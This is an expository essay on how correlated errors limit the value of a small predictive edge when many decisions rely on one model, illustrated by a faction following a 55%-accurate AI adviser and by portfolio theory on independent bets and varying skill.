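# Correlated errors when many decisions rely on one predictive model

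## Edges, errors and independence

Two errors are correlated when the occurrence of one makes the other more likely. This matters especially when many decisions rely on a single predictive model. People usually justify trusting a model that only slightly beats guesswork by arguing that its mistakes will even out over a long run. This holds if the mistakes are roughly independent, but if they cluster, a long run gives much less protection than its length suggests.

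The claim at issue applies that case to politics. Suppose a faction, meaning a small group that makes a long series of political decisions in pursuit of power, has an AI adviser that picks the better option 55% of the time, while its rivals do so 50% of the time. Nobody would notice the difference on any one decision. But according to the claim, the faction would almost surely come out ahead over several hundred decisions, much as a casino does after a year of roulette.

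Traders make the same argument. Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims* repeats a remark from Zuckerman's book *The Man Who Solved the Market*. Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive of the hedge fund firm Renaissance Technologies, allegedly told a friend that its Medallion fund was right on 50.75% of its millions of trades, and that "you can make billions that way." This is hearsay, and Renaissance declined to comment. It is at least plausible, because Medallion reportedly holds thousands of short-term positions at a time, some of which gain when prices rise and others when they fall, so a general slump that hurts one set tends to help the other. A faction makes hundreds of decisions at most, and it usually cannot take both sides of a question.

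According to the "fundamental law of active management" in investment theory, a manager's risk-adjusted performance rises with skill and with the number of independent bets. Menchero (2017) points out in *Rethinking the Fundamental Law of Active Management* that earlier versions of the law gave no way to calculate that number for a realistic portfolio. Counting trades is not enough, because a thousand trades that all depend on one interest rate are not a thousand independent bets.

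### Edge, noise and bias

An edge is the amount by which a predictor's chance of being right exceeds that of a rival or a coin toss. Someone who bets that a fair die will land on three or higher has a four in six chance of winning, which is an edge of about 17 percentage points over a coin toss. The adviser is right 55% of the time, so its edge over a coin toss is 5 points. If the rivals acquire an equally accurate adviser, the faction loses its edge over them, even though its advice is as good as before. An adviser with a hit rate of 55% may still be good. Political outcomes contain irreducible uncertainty, the part that no forecaster could have foreseen from the information available, and on some questions 55% may be close to the best that anyone could do.

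A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy has a bias, an error in a consistent direction. A scale that gives a different reading every time, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, has noise. The blogger Jason Collins takes this comparison from a 2016 *Harvard Business Review* article by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and co-authors, and adds figures for noise in skilled human judgment. When pathologists rated the severity of the same biopsy twice, their two ratings correlated at only 0.63. Software programmers' estimates for the same project differed by a median of 71%.

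Both kinds of error usually occur together. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, an interview about the 2021 book *Noise*, Kahneman's co-author Olivier Sibony gives the example of several people who each guess how long it will take to redecorate a kitchen. Nearly everyone guesses too low, and the average shortfall is the bias. The guesses also differ, and that spread is the noise. Averaging the guesses removes most of the noise but none of the bias. In the same way, the average of twenty readings on the noisy scale will be near the true weight, but on the heavy scale it will still be two kilos out.

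A constant bias does no harm when a decision depends only on differences or rankings. A scale that is always off by two kilos still measures weight change correctly, and an adviser that overrates every candidate's chances by the same amount still ranks the candidates correctly. But if the decision depends on the absolute level, such as whether any candidate has enough support to be worth backing, the adviser will repeatedly err in the same direction.

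People can rarely tell from a single bad result which kind of error produced it. In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman holds that noise is a statistical phenomenon that nobody can identify in one judgment, whereas people can recognise bias in a single decision, such as rejecting a job candidate because she is a woman. That seems right when the reason for the decision is visible. It helps less when a faction loses an early election that its adviser recommended. The adviser may tend to overrate the government's popularity or may have been unlucky once, and only a series of such calls would distinguish the two.

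### Independence and correlation

Errors are independent when being wrong on one decision gives no information about being wrong on another, and correlated when it does. Throws of a fair die are independent, so a gambler who has lost five in a row is no more or less likely to lose the sixth.

Two witnesses tell a court that the getaway car was blue, but both got the colour from the same newspaper, which had it wrong. Their agreement is no stronger evidence than the newspaper report alone. The misprint is a common cause, a single fact that produces several errors at once. The same thing can happen in a meeting. Sibony describes one in which everyone is to estimate next year's inflation and the boss speaks first. The others drift towards her figure, so the average of their estimates holds little more information than hers alone. He advises collecting the judgments separately before combining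 them.

Suppose a witness who is colour-blind without knowing it testifies at ten different trials. He confuses a red car with a green one in March and a red coat with a green one in June. His errors are correlated, even if no other witness makes them, because they all come from one defect. They appear only where colour matters, and he may be excellent on heights, times and faces. Such a weakness is a blind spot, a kind of situation in which a predictor is reliably wrong and gives no sign of it.

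The newspaper readers are a human example of correlation across models, where different models tend to be wrong on the same question. The colour-blind witness is an example of correlation across decisions, where one model's errors on different decisions tend to occur together. How strong either correlation looks depends partly on what the observer knows. A judge who had seen the witness's eye test would know which parts of his testimony to discount, and would no longer be surprised by one error after another.

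### One model for many decisions, many models for one question

Correlation between voters and correlation between decisions share a vocabulary because the same mathematics describes both. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if each voter is independently right more than half the time, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. The theorem also applies to one adviser making many decisions. If the adviser is independently right more than half the time, the chance that it gets most of its decisions right approaches certainty as the number of decisions grows. The first case requires independence between voters and the second requires independence between decisions, and one does not imply the other.

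Both kinds of correlation can be shown on a grid with a row for each model, a column for each decision, and a cross wherever a model was wrong. Correlation across models appears as crosses in the same columns, and correlation across decisions appears as crosses bunched along a row, for example in the columns that concern foreign policy. Either pattern can occur without the other. Two copies of one model may have identical rows, so that they always fail together, while the crosses within each row fall at random. A faction that used either copy would see its errors average out. In another case, one model may fail on nearly every foreign question and a second on nearly every budget question. Their crosses never share a column, yet a faction that relied on one of them would be wrong about a whole area of policy.

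How much copies of a model overlap in their errors does not show whether those errors cluster across related questions. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had ten copies of one language model trade on 50 questions and compared which questions each copy got wrong. The errors overlapped so heavily that the ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and the group was right on 67.6% of questions, against 70.2% for a single copy working alone. The 1.4 figure can't show whether the wrong answers clustered by subject, because it would be the same if the questions were reordered or their topics relabelled.

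Discussions of algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model or very similar ones, make it easy to confuse errors that several deciders share on one case with errors that are correlated across different cases. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) gives the everyday worry about the first kind, that a person whom one lender turns down gains little by applying to others if they all use the same model. But *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) defines monoculture as the use of a single algorithm for all decisions across a domain, which also includes many different cases. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes the concern as a shared model's errors becoming "perfectly correlated across contexts". This is true almost by definition when several institutions judge the same applicant, since the same model given the same input tends to return the same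 mistake, but it does not follow for different applicants or different decisions.

*Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026) considers many farms that each take fertilizer advice from one model. If different farms use different models, the region may suffer less from farms all making errors at once. But each farm still relies on one model, so its own error does not average out. The same is true of a faction with a single adviser.

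Researchers can also put the same question to the same model many times. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, did this with Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all of which newer models have since overtaken. They generally took at least 30 samples per question on science, general knowledge, coding and safety tasks, and split the error into a part that was the same on every run (bias) and a part that changed from run to run (variance). The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. The result qualifies Sibony's remark in the McKinsey Quarterly interview that a machine will give the same judgments as long as the algorithm stays the same, since the judgments of language models, as people ordinarily run them, vary from run to run.

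Each run draws new randomness, so the part of a model's error that varies between runs cannot by itself correlate one decision with another, and long deliberation seems to enlarge that part. The part that stays the same across runs may or may not correlate decisions. If a model gives the same wrong answer to question 12 on all 30 runs, the cause may be a quirk of that question or a mistaken belief that also leads to wrong answers on questions 13 to 40, and rerunning question 12 cannot show which.

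The baseline for "independent" errors needs care. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) observes that many models get difficult questions wrong, so part of their shared error may come from the difficulty of the questions rather than any special similarity between the models. Likewise, an adviser that fails five times in one month may have a blind spot, or the month may have brought five decisions that any adviser would have got wrong.

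### What it means to rely on a model

A group can delegate more or less of a decision to a model. When it delegates least, the model only supplies a forecast, such as the chance that a coalition partner will leave over a tax rise, and the members decide what to do. They can weigh the forecast against their own knowledge, and an error affects only the decisions that depend on the forecast.

A faction relies on a model more when the model also supplies the options, because the faction then chooses only among those options. If the model habitually leaves out, for example, every option that involves conceding something to an opponent, the omission affects all the faction's decisions, even though no individual forecast looks wrong. This sort of error is hard to catch afterwards, because each choice will look sensible among the courses considered.

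A faction relies on a model most fully when it adopts whatever course the model recommends. The result then depends on the model's estimate of what will happen, its selection of what to consider and its weighting of the faction's aims. Members may keep a right to overrule the model, but this helps only if they have information that the model lacks and use their veto. If they overrule it often, the faction's errors come from both the members and the model, so the model's hit rate no longer describes the faction's.

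Governments have started to build systems of this type. On 2 September 2026 the Cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved the Cabinet AI Advisor. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, it consists of 32 specialised AI advisers that assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each subject before the Cabinet and present recommendations from an approved set of sources. The Cabinet also approved a system for issuing its decisions, with support from the AI Advisor. In the terms above, the impact assessments are forecasts and the recommendations come close to choices. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) adds that the system will link new topics to relevant past Cabinet decisions and give a final recommendation on each subject.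 These links should make policy more consistent, but they could also carry a mistaken premise from an old decision into a new one. The official statement gives no detail on whether one underlying model drives all the advisers. If one does, they are more like the newspaper's readers than 32 separate witnesses. In any case, they all share the approved set of sources.

### A faction with 100 decisions

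Suppose a dozen people want to gain control of their party and then of the government, and they consult one AI adviser throughout. (Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) raises a more extreme possibility, in which a head of state relies on AI systems' strategic advice to seize power.) Over several years they face 100 decisions, such as whether to back a rival's bill, when to force a leadership vote, which regional boss to court, and whether to respond to a scandal. Each decision has two options, one of which would serve them better. They always follow the adviser's recommendation, which is right 55% of the time. Their opponents, who have no such adviser, are right 50% of the time. All decisions count equally, and the faction comes out ahead if it gets more than half of them right.

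Most of these conditions don't hold in real politics. Some decisions matter far more than others, a bad enough early mistake can end the series of decisions, and people may argue for years about which course was better. Because the simplifications favour the claim, they are a reasonable place to start testing it.

The set-up leaves open how the wrong recommendations are distributed. With one possible adviser, each of the 100 recommendations has an independent 55% chance of being right. Another possible adviser bases most of its recommendations on a single assumption, perhaps that voters in provincial towns care more about prices than about national prestige. If the assumption holds, this adviser is right much more than 55% of the time. If it fails, the adviser is right less than half the time for as long as it relies on the assumption. Averaged over the two possibilities, it is still right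 55% of the time, so a faction that knows only the hit rate cannot tell which adviser it has.

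## How small edges add up and what correlation changes

The faction's two possible advisers are each right 55% of the time, but the total number of right decisions can vary more around its average with one than with the other.

### The spread of a total

Each decision scores 1 if the adviser is right and 0 if it is wrong, and p is the chance of being right. The average score is p. The variance, which measures spread, is the average squared distance from that average, and it equals p(1−p). For an adviser that is right 55% of the time, the variance is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475.

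Over n decisions the expected total is np, however the decisions are connected, because the average of a sum always equals the sum of the averages. Variances do not add so simply. The variance of a sum equals the sum of the separate variances plus a covariance for every pair of decisions, counted once in each order. The covariance measures how far two scores move together. There are n(n−1) of these terms, and if every pair of decisions has the same correlation ρ (rho), each of them equals ρp(1−p). Adding everything up gives

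variance of the total = np(1−p) × [1 + (n−1)ρ]

The bracket equals 1 when ρ is zero, leaving only the independent part, and grows with every added decision when ρ is positive. With 100 decisions and a correlation of 0.1, it is 10.9, so the variance is almost eleven times as large as under independence.

The same result can be put as a number of decisions. The share of decisions that the adviser gets right has a variance of p(1−p)/n under independence, and correlation multiplies this by the same bracket. The effective number of decisions is the number of independent decisions that would give the same reliability as the larger, correlated set, and it is therefore

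effective number = n / [1 + (n−1)ρ]

For any positive correlation ρ, the effective number of independent decisions never exceeds 1/ρ. When ρ is 0.1, the limit is 10, and 100 decisions are equivalent to about 9.2 independent ones. Increasing the total to 1,000 raises that to only about 9.9, so the last 900 decisions add less than one.

Similar arithmetic applies when several sources of information bear on a single question. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on their combined precision tend to be "remarkably low".

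### The 55% adviser

A correlation of 0.1 is hard to notice from one decision to the next. The adviser's chance of being right on another decision is 59.5% if it has just been right and 49.5% if it has just been wrong. At a correlation of 0.01, the chances are 55.45% and 54.45%.

If the decisions are independent, the claim about the faction is correct. Over 100 decisions, the faction gets 55 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. It has about an 82% chance of getting more right than wrong and a further 5% chance of an even split. The chance of getting more right than wrong rises to about 97.5% for 400 decisions and 99.9% for 1,000. Beating the rivals' total is a little harder, because their luck varies too. If the rivals toss a coin on 100 decisions of their own, the faction gets more right than they do about 74% of the time.

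With a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of decisions, the expected number correct out of 100 is still 55, but the standard deviation rises from 5 to more than 16. The chance of getting more right than wrong falls to about 61%. With 1,000 decisions it is still only about 62%, and adding more does not raise it further. Even a correlation of 0.01 makes 1,000 decisions worth only about 91 independent ones. The chance of getting more right than wrong is then 83%, roughly what 100 independent decisions would give. These probabilities assume that the number correct follows a normal distribution.

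Small edges add up on average even when they are not independent, but correlation makes the result less reliable. Suppose a thousand factions each used an adviser that is right 55% of the time and makes correlated errors, with nothing linking one faction's adviser to another's. Together they would get about 55% of their decisions right, just as they would if the errors were independent. If the correlation were 1, each faction would get every decision right or every decision wrong, and about 55% of factions would get them all right. A single faction would experience only one of these outcomes, so it could be wrong every time even though the average is unchanged.

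### An accuracy that can change

Errors can be correlated because decisions share a regime, a state of the world in which the model's accuracy is stable. When the regime ends, that accuracy can change for every decision at once. Assuming equal correlation between all pairs of decisions is convenient, but it doesn't describe how the correlation arises.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that the adviser's central assumption about voters holds, and that it either holds or fails for the whole series. The adviser is right 58% of the time if it holds and only 28% of the time if it fails. The average accuracy is 0.9 × 58% + 0.1 × 28% = 55%, as before.

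The errors are independent within each regime, but they are correlated for someone who doesn't know which regime holds, because a wrong recommendation is weak evidence that the assumption has failed. One error raises the probability of the bad regime from 10% to 16%, and one success lowers it to about 5%. The correlation is the variance of the accuracy across regimes divided by p(1−p). The accuracy is 3 percentage points above its average with probability 0.9 and 27 points below it with probability 0.1, so the variance is 0.0081. Dividing this by p(1−p) = 0.2475 gives a correlation of about 0.03.

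With 1,000 decisions, the faction almost certainly comes out ahead in the good regime, where it can expect to get 580 right with a standard deviation of about 16. In the bad regime it can expect to get 280 right and has practically no chance of coming out ahead. Its overall probability of success is therefore about 90%, and making more decisions cannot raise it. If errors were independent, the probability of failure would be less than one in a thousand rather than one in ten.

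Over 100 decisions, however, the regimes slightly raise the overall probability of success, to about 84% from 82% under independence, because the good regime brings success about 94% of the time. The adviser is a little more accurate than its average in nine cases out of ten, and over a short series this matters more than the rare bad case. The two probabilities are about equal at 150 decisions, and after that independence gives the better chance.

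The example also shows that correlation alone does not determine the chance of success. A normal curve with the correlation of 0.03 gives about a 71% chance of success over 1,000 decisions. The true figure in the two-regime case is 90%, because the risk is concentrated in one rare and severe state instead of being spread evenly on both sides of the average. The curve therefore understates the adviser's chance of passing the 50% mark, but it would also understate how bad a typical failure is. When the faction fails in the two-regime case, it usually gets around 720 of the 1,000 decisions wrong.

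Over a long series, the probability of success comes close to the probability that the regime in force has an accuracy above 50%. If the adviser were right 58% of the time in one regime and 52% in another, each equally likely, its errors would still be correlated and its effective number of decisions would never exceed 275. Yet the faction would almost surely come out ahead, because the adviser's accuracy is above 50% in both regimes. The chance of a regime in which the adviser does worse than a coin toss is what limits the faction's long-run probability of success.

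### When success needs an unusually good run

So far, success has meant getting more than half the decisions right, but a small opposition faction may need more. Suppose it can take power only if at least 65 of its 100 decisions are right. This is unlikely if errors are independent, because 65 is about two standard deviations above the expected 55. Correlation widens the spread of outcomes in both directions, which makes reaching 65 more likely.

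| 100 decisions, 55 right on average | More than 50 right | At least 65 right | 40 or fewer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 82% | 3% | 0.2% |
| Correlation of 0.1 between all pairs | 61% | 28% | 19% |
| Two regimes (58% or 28% accuracy) | 84% | 8% | 10% |

With a correlation of 0.1, the faction that needs 65 is about ten times as likely to succeed as it would be with independent errors, but it is also far more likely to have a disastrous run. That may be good for a group with little to lose and bad for a governing faction that needs only to avoid collapse. When totals are spread symmetrically around their average, correlation generally makes targets above the average more likely to be reached and targets below it less likely. The value of the 55% adviser therefore depends on how its errors are distributed and how much success the faction requires.

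### The fundamental law of active management

Richard Grinold, who published the fundamental law of active management in 1989, stated it as a formula:

information ratio = information coefficient × √breadth

The information ratio is a portfolio's average return above a benchmark, divided by the standard deviation of that extra return. The information coefficient measures skill as the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. Breadth is the number of independent bets, usually counted per year. On yes-or-no questions where both answers are equally likely, an adviser that is right 55% of the time has an information coefficient of 0.10, its hit rate minus its miss rate. For 100 independent decisions, the law gives a ratio of 0.10 × √100 = 1, and for 1,000 it gives about 3.2. At a ratio of 1, the expected gain equals one standard deviation, which under a normal distribution gives an 84% chance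 of finishing ahead. This agrees with the 82% above if half of the even splits count as wins.

Mauboussin and Callahan (2020), in *Dispersion and Alpha Conversion*, retell an example that Grinold and Ronald Kahn used to explain the law. A casino has an edge of 2.7% on a bet on red at a roulette wheel with 37 pockets. Its information ratio is 0.027 on one bet and 27 on a million bets, although the edge on each bet is the same. Mauboussin and Callahan also report that, among nearly 1,900 American equity mutual funds over the three years to March 2020, the average ratio was −0.20 and the top quarter averaged 0.87. Part of the gap between the funds and the casino is probably due to most funds having less skill than the casino has edge. Correlation may also contribute, because spins of a roulette wheel are independent, while a fund's holdings share exposures such as interest rates.

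The law is hard to apply mainly because it counts only independent decisions. CFA Institute's *Analysis of Active Portfolio Management*, part of the 2026 curriculum for a professional investment qualification, lists among the law's limitations its definition of breadth as the number of independent decisions. Michaud, Esch and Michaud go further in *Estimation Error and the Fundamental Law of Active Management*, arguing that investors who cite the law to justify adding securities or trading more frequently will often defeat their own purpose, because the theory ignores errors in estimating its inputs. They work at a firm that sells its own portfolio methods, but their warning applies equally to a faction that counts decisions and assumes that the adviser's edge is known.

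### Corrections for correlated bets

The original law assumes that the returns of different securities are uncorrelated once the movement of the whole market is removed. Clarke, de Silva and Thorley (2006), in *The Fundamental Law of Active Portfolio Management*, dropped this assumption and derived exact equations from the full set of correlations. They found that breadth then becomes ambiguous, because it depends on how a manager's forecasts line up with the correlations as well as on the number of securities. The forecasts have less breadth if the manager tends to give all the securities in an industry similar rankings than if the rankings are unrelated to industry. If the forecasts are entirely unrelated to the common factors that move the securities, breadth equals the number of securities, even though their returns are correlated.

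Correlated securities can even help an investor who bets on one against another. A manager who expects stock A to do better than stock B might buy A and sell B. If the two tend to rise and fall together, their common movement cancels out, and the bet depends almost entirely on the difference the manager forecast. Clarke and colleagues put the breadth of such a pair at 18 when the correlation is 0.8. Their own definition and Menchero's later formula both give 10, but Clarke and colleagues are right that correlation increases the breadth.

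CFA Institute's *Technical Appendix to Analysis of Active Portfolio Management* extends the same point to any number of securities. If every pair has the same correlation ρ, breadth is N/[1 + (N−1)ρ], which is the effective number derived above. But in the appendix, the measure of skill rises when the correlation is positive. For a manager who takes equal and opposite positions across the securities, this rise outweighs the loss of breadth, and the information ratio improves. So the relevant correlation is between the outcomes of the bets, given which side of each the investor takes. A faction that backs one leader, one bill and one coalition has few ways to offset the risk those bets share, so the breadth formula alone is the better guide for it.

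Menchero calculated how a small shared risk reduces the value of making many bets. He considered 2,500 stocks that all respond to one factor, and a manager whose forecasts line up with it. Without the factor, the square root of breadth is 50. If the factor's volatility is just 5% of the volatility specific to each stock, the square root falls below 20, so the 2,500 bets are worth fewer than 400 independent ones. The implied correlation between the outcomes of two typical bets is only about 0.0025. The effective-number formula gives about 345 bets for that correlation, in line with his result.

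He also applied his measure to actual American stocks as of April 2015. For bets on company growth across the Russell 3000, an index of roughly 3,000 companies, the square of his measure corresponds to more than 1,700 independent bets. For bets on company size across the same index, it corresponds to about 90.

Polakow and Gebbie (2006) counted the independent dimensions of a market in *How Many Independent Bets Are There?*. They used 3.6 years of daily data on 37 of the most heavily traded shares on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange. They extracted uncorrelated patterns from the correlations between these shares and kept only those that accounted for at least as much variation as one average share. No more than nine remained. Grinold's law uses the square root of breadth, so the relevant figure was 3, whereas 37 independent shares would have given about 6. Adding South African government bonds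 raised the count only to ten, because the exchange rate, interest rates and commodity prices affect both shares and bonds. The cut-off is a rule of thumb, and a different one would give a somewhat different count.

Polakow and Gebbie also doubt that skill stays constant as breadth grows. On the usual reading of the law, a manager who is right on 60% of bets has a ratio of 0.20 with one bet, 0.45 with five and 0.90 with twenty. They object that each new independent dimension requires a new set of skills. The objection matters for a faction that wants to reduce correlation by using its adviser on more varied questions. If the adviser has a 60% chance of being right on each of 50 decisions about party politics, and its errors are independent, the faction has about a 90% chance of getting more of them right than wrong. If the faction adds 50 independent decisions on trade policy, where the adviser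 is no better than a coin flip, its chance of getting more of the 100 right than wrong falls to about 82%, because the new decisions add only noise.

Unequal stakes also reduce the effective number, even when errors are independent. Polakow and Gebbie describe a measure equal to 1 divided by the sum of the squared portfolio weights, which is 100 for 100 equal bets and 1 if all the money is on one bet. If one of the faction's decisions counts as much as the other 99 together, the measure is about 4. The faction then has a 55% chance of coming out ahead, because it can win only if it gets the large decision right. Stakes can also help the faction. Mauboussin and Callahan point out that an investor can be wrong most of the time and still do well. They show that a manager who is right on 30% of bets, with an average gain 2.6 times the average loss, has about the same information ratio as one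 who is right on 80% of bets, with an average gain only 0.3 times the average loss.

### Skill that varies over time

The correction closest to the two-regime example concerns skill that rises and falls. Qian and Hua (2004), in *Active Risk and Information Ratio*, studied 60 common stock-picking strategies on American shares, using quarterly data from 1987 to 2003. They removed each portfolio's exposure to every common factor in a standard commercial risk model and set it up so that the model predicted a volatility of 5% a year. The actual volatility averaged 7.7% and ranged from 5.0% to 13.1%.

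Qian and Hua traced the extra risk to changes in each strategy's information coefficient from quarter to quarter. If a strategy's forecasts work well across thousands of stocks in one quarter and badly in the next, its errors within a quarter share a cause, and spreading money over more stocks does not remove that risk. They therefore replaced the law with a simpler ratio, the average information coefficient divided by its standard deviation over time, which does not depend on the number of stocks.

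Two of the strategies picked shares that looked cheap, one by comparing profits with the value of the company and the other by comparing expected earnings with the share price. The first earned 6.2% a year above the benchmark and the second 3.3%. If their volatility had been 5%, as the risk model predicted, their information ratios would have been about 1.24 and 0.66. The actual ratios were 0.90 and 0.38, so the risk model's prediction overstated the second strategy's ratio by more than 70%.

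The variability of skill was fairly stable. Qian and Hua measured it for each strategy in the first half of the period and used it to adjust the risk target in the second half. Average volatility then came out at 4.7%, much closer to the intended 5%. The adjustment worked because each strategy had a record of many quarters, in good conditions and bad. A faction observed in only one regime has no comparable record.

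*The fundamental law of active management* (Ding and Martin, 2017) extends the law to cover changing skill. The information ratio rises with average skill and the number of assets, and falls as skill becomes more volatile. As the number of assets grows, it approaches an upper limit equal to Qian and Hua's ratio. For the faction with two regimes, the information coefficient is 0.16 in the good regime and −0.44 in the bad one, with an average of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.18. Its information ratio therefore can't exceed 0.10/0.18, or about 0.56. If its decisions were independent, the information ratio would pass 3 by the thousandth decision.

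### Dependence that still averages out

Independent errors average out, but errors can also average out when they are correlated. If the correlation varies from pair to pair, the variance formula still holds with ρ replaced by the average correlation over all pairs. As the number of decisions grows, the share that the adviser gets right settles at its long-run average exactly when that average correlation shrinks towards zero. Even strong correlations don't prevent this if each decision is correlated with only a limited number of others, because the correlated pairs become a shrinking fraction of all pairs.

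Suppose the faction's decisions come in batches of ten, such as all the choices in one budget fight. Outcomes within a batch have a correlation of 0.5, and different batches are independent. Each batch is then equivalent to about 1.8 independent decisions. The faction's chance of getting more decisions right than wrong is about 65% at 100 decisions, about 91% at 1,000, and nearly 100% at 10,000. With a correlation of 0.1 between all pairs, the chance is slightly lower at 100 decisions and still only about 62% at 10,000. Correlation within batches therefore raises the number of decisions the faction needs, but it doesn't limit how high the chance can go.

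Correlation that fades with time behaves the same way. If the correlation is 0.5 between consecutive decisions, 0.25 between decisions two steps apart, 0.125 between decisions three steps apart, and so on, a long series is worth about a third as many independent decisions. The correlation can fade more slowly, as long as its average goes to zero, but the required series can then be very long.

In the two-regime case, the bad regime limits the faction's chance of success because it lasts through every decision. If a new regime began every 100 decisions, with the same 10% chance of being bad each time, the faction would have about a 92% chance of success over 1,000 decisions and would be almost certain to succeed over 10,000. But a faction that makes 100 decisions in several years would need centuries to make 10,000, so a regime that lasts a decade is effectively permanent for it.

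## What makes one model's errors alike, and why past success can hide it

An adviser that misjudges a tax vote may also misjudge a leadership contest, usually because many of its recommendations depend on the same flawed assumption, data or aim. The formulas for correlated errors need only a value for ρ, which doesn't show why the errors are correlated.

### Where shared errors come from

An omitted variable is a factor that affects the outcome but that the model doesn't use. Omitting it correlates the model's errors when it pushes many decisions the same way. Suppose the faction's adviser predicts how members of parliament will vote from their party, their majority and their past votes, but ignores who finances their campaigns. One donor finances forty of them. While he stays out of politics, the predictions are good. When he turns against the faction, the adviser overestimates its support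 on every bill where those forty votes matter. The adviser also ignores which members slept badly, but different members sleep badly each time, so this omission only adds noise.

Jorion (2009), in *Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis*, describes traders who bought a company's bond together with a credit default swap, a contract that pays out if the company defaults. The two should offset each other. Most risk systems treated both as exposure to a single factor and left out the gap between their prices, so the pair looked almost riskless. In 2008 the gap widened sharply and caused large losses. Buying the bonds of more companies gave little protection, because the systems left out the same thing for all of them.

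Training data from one period can cause a similar problem. A risk manager who estimated the volatility of the American stock market from 2005 and 2006 would have had about 500 daily observations, all from an unusually quiet period, and would have understated the risk of the next two years. Hourly prices from the same two years would have made the estimate more precise but no more accurate. Jorion puts average volatility from 2004 to 2006 at 0.7% a day and argues that this low volatility led many financial institutions to enter 2007 with high levels of debt. Likewise, an adviser trained on a thousand local contests from one decade has learned only from that decade's conditions.

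A developer can also train a model towards a mistaken objective. Suppose the faction wants to hold office in five years, but the developer trains the adviser to recommend whatever will most improve the faction's poll rating a month later, because monthly polls are plentiful. The adviser will tend to favour tax cuts over reforms that hurt at first, and public quarrels over quiet bargains. The polls may rise as it forecasts, so the faction will find nothing wrong if it checks the advice against them. More polling data will only make the adviser better at raising the next month's rating.

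A sound model can still make correlated errors if its information is flawed. If the adviser learns about public opinion from one polling firm, and the firm reaches too few people in rural districts, the same distortion will affect the adviser's choice of candidates, bills and election dates. Replacing the adviser would not help, because the new one would read the same polls. Banks have this problem too. According to Mondaq's *Validating Models Under SR 26-2*, a bank's models for loan losses, liquidity and capital planning may share assumptions, economic scenarios and vendors, which can create correlated risk across the bank even when each model is modest.

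Finally, a change of regime can make a model less accurate on many decisions at once. An adviser may have learned correctly that members of parliament obey their party leaders, and then a new voting system lets members win seats without the leaders' support. In 2008, as Jorion notes, sudden restrictions on short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price) disrupted hedging strategies. A longer history would have helped the risk manager with two years of quiet data, but it would have been little help in anticipating a rule that regulators had not yet made.

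The causes often act together. An advisory model trained while prices were stable may leave out inflation because it never varied enough to matter, and then fail when prices rise. One could blame the omitted variable, the training period or the change in economic conditions, but adding inflation to the inputs achieves little unless the model also has data from a time when inflation was high.

### Blind spots, hard questions and bad luck

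A common cause can give a model a blind spot, but from the outside several other things look similar.

Accuracy is how often an adviser is right overall, so an adviser that is right 95% of the time can still have a blind spot if its errors include nearly every decision about the army. One that is right 55% of the time on every kind of question has low accuracy but no blind spot.

An overconfident adviser gives its recommendations higher probabilities than the results justify. Suppose that, on every subject, the adviser is right 70% of the time when it gives a recommendation a 90% chance. The faction can correct for this by reading 90% as 70%. The faction cannot correct for an undiscovered blind spot this way, because recommendations given a 90% chance might be right 95% of the time on budgets and 20% of the time on foreign affairs.

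A hard question is one that nobody could answer reliably from the available information. A good adviser gives both options a probability near 50%, so the faction knows not to stake much on the answer. With a blind spot, the adviser is confidently wrong, often on a question that someone else would have found easy. For example, the adviser might recommend publicly insulting a regional boss when a local organiser might know that the boss never forgives a public insult.

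Bad luck can cause a large loss even when the model is right. Jorion describes a share portfolio that moves half as much as the market. American shares fell 38% in 2008, so the portfolio should have lost about 19%. Such a fall was not unprecedented, since shares had lost 43% in 1931. If the owner's risk model had included such years at their proper frequency, the loss would not be evidence against the model.

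People who have lost money have an obvious reason to blame a rare event. In *Failures in Risk Management* (2000), Kimball called this explanation the "hundred-year storm" and argued that firms fail far more often because they misestimated the range of outcomes than because of such events. He used monthly returns for large American stocks from 1926 to 1997 to test the common assumption that returns follow a normal distribution. Under that assumption, about 9 of the 864 months should have brought a loss of more than 12.25%, but 16 did. If the assumption held and the months were independent, 16 or more such losses would occur less than 2% of the time. This is fair evidence against the assumption, though weaker if bad months tend to cluster.

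The most useful test is whether anyone could have predicted the direction of the errors using only what was known at the time. If someone could have said "it will overrate us again, because this is a rural seat", the adviser has a blind spot. If nobody could have done better, the errors came from irreducible uncertainty.

### Two perfect forecasters

Shared errors do not prove that a model has a blind spot. Suppose two forecasters always state the best probability that anyone could give from what is knowable in advance, and both give a bill a 70% chance of passing. The error is the outcome, 1 if the bill passes and 0 if it fails, minus the stated probability. Both forecasters then have an error of 0.3 if the bill passes and −0.7 if it fails. Over a thousand bills, their errors are always identical, so the correlation between them is exactly 1, even though nobody could improve on either forecaster.

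The correlation comes entirely from the events, which surprise both forecasters equally. It remains high when the forecasters are imperfect. Suppose the true probability is always 70%, and each forecaster's estimate is 10 percentage points too high or too low, at random and independently of the other's. The variance of the outcome is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and each forecaster's own mistakes add 0.01. Only the 0.21 is shared, so the correlation between their errors is 0.21/0.22, or about 0.95. Anyone who saw only this figure might conclude that the two forecasters think alike, although their mistakes are independent.

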